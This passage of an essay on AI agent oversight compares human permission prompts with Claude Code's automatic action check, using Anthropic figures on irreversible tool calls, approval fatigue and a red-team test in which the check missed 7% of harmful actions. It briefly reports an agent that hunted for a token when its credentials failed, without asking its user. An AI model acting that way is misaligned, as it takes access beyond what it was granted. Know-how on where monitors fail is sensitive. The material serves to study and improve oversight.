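None of these methods helps an agent that has entered a real trap. A homing sequence can at most identify which state of the trap the agent is in. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the veto in *Leave no Trace* can't learn to block a dangerous state until the agent has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. With PAINT, the agent calls for help only after it appears to be stuck, and the method assumes that a person can then fix the problem. For example, a robot can't retrieve a mug that has rolled out of its reach, but a person easily can. Training would have ended at the first of those 100 interventions if nobody could have repaired the damage.

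### How often agents do something irreversible

Whether constant asking is worthwhile depends partly on how common irreversible actions are. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

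Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent making 200 tool calls would have an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, if such actions were spread evenly. The sample came from a single company, and almost half of it was software engineering. Some of the actions may have been simulated, and Claude judged each call without seeing the customer's whole system.

Anthropic also studied when its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to consult its user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to get approval before an action (11%) or request missing credentials or access (12%). When the PocketOS agent's credentials failed, it looked for a token instead of asking the user. Anthropic warns that Claude may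 not be stopping at the right moments.

New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems reasonable for most coding work, but users will usually interrupt too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

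### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Some users turned the prompts off completely. In March 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which an automatic check reviews each action before it runs. By August the company was making this the default for most individual and team users.

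Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, approving commands without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the automatic check did equally well throughout.

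Requiring both kinds of approval would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) and missed 110. The automatic check alone would have caught only 6 fewer.

Real users approved 97% of permission prompts, even though people may be more careful with their own systems than with a test environment. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work might explain part of the gap. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although outside firms ran the tester experiment and some of the attack tests.

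The automatic check also misses some harmful actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and it missed 7% of them even after improvements. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users did much worse than the check in the experiment, yet they may end up reviewing the kinds of actions it repeatedly blocks. However, a user who has just seen three blocked actions may read the next prompt more carefully.

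These results also show that approving commands at a permission prompt is very different from what the mentors in the theory do, which is choose the action themselves. If the person approving a command fails to notice a problem, the harm goes ahead. Cohen and Hutter made a similar point about supervisors who watch an agent and step in when necessary. A mentor who would never cause a certain disaster by accident might still not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to it.

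Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code asks them to approve whole plans, they reject 39% of the plans. Some of these rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. With 0.8% of actions irreversible, an agent that asked only before those actions would interrupt a 200-step task once or twice instead of 200 times. Its user might then still be reading the requests when a dangerous command came up. However, something would first have to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

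Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The owner of a live database knows things about it that an automatic check may not account for, and has far more reason than a paid tester to read the command.
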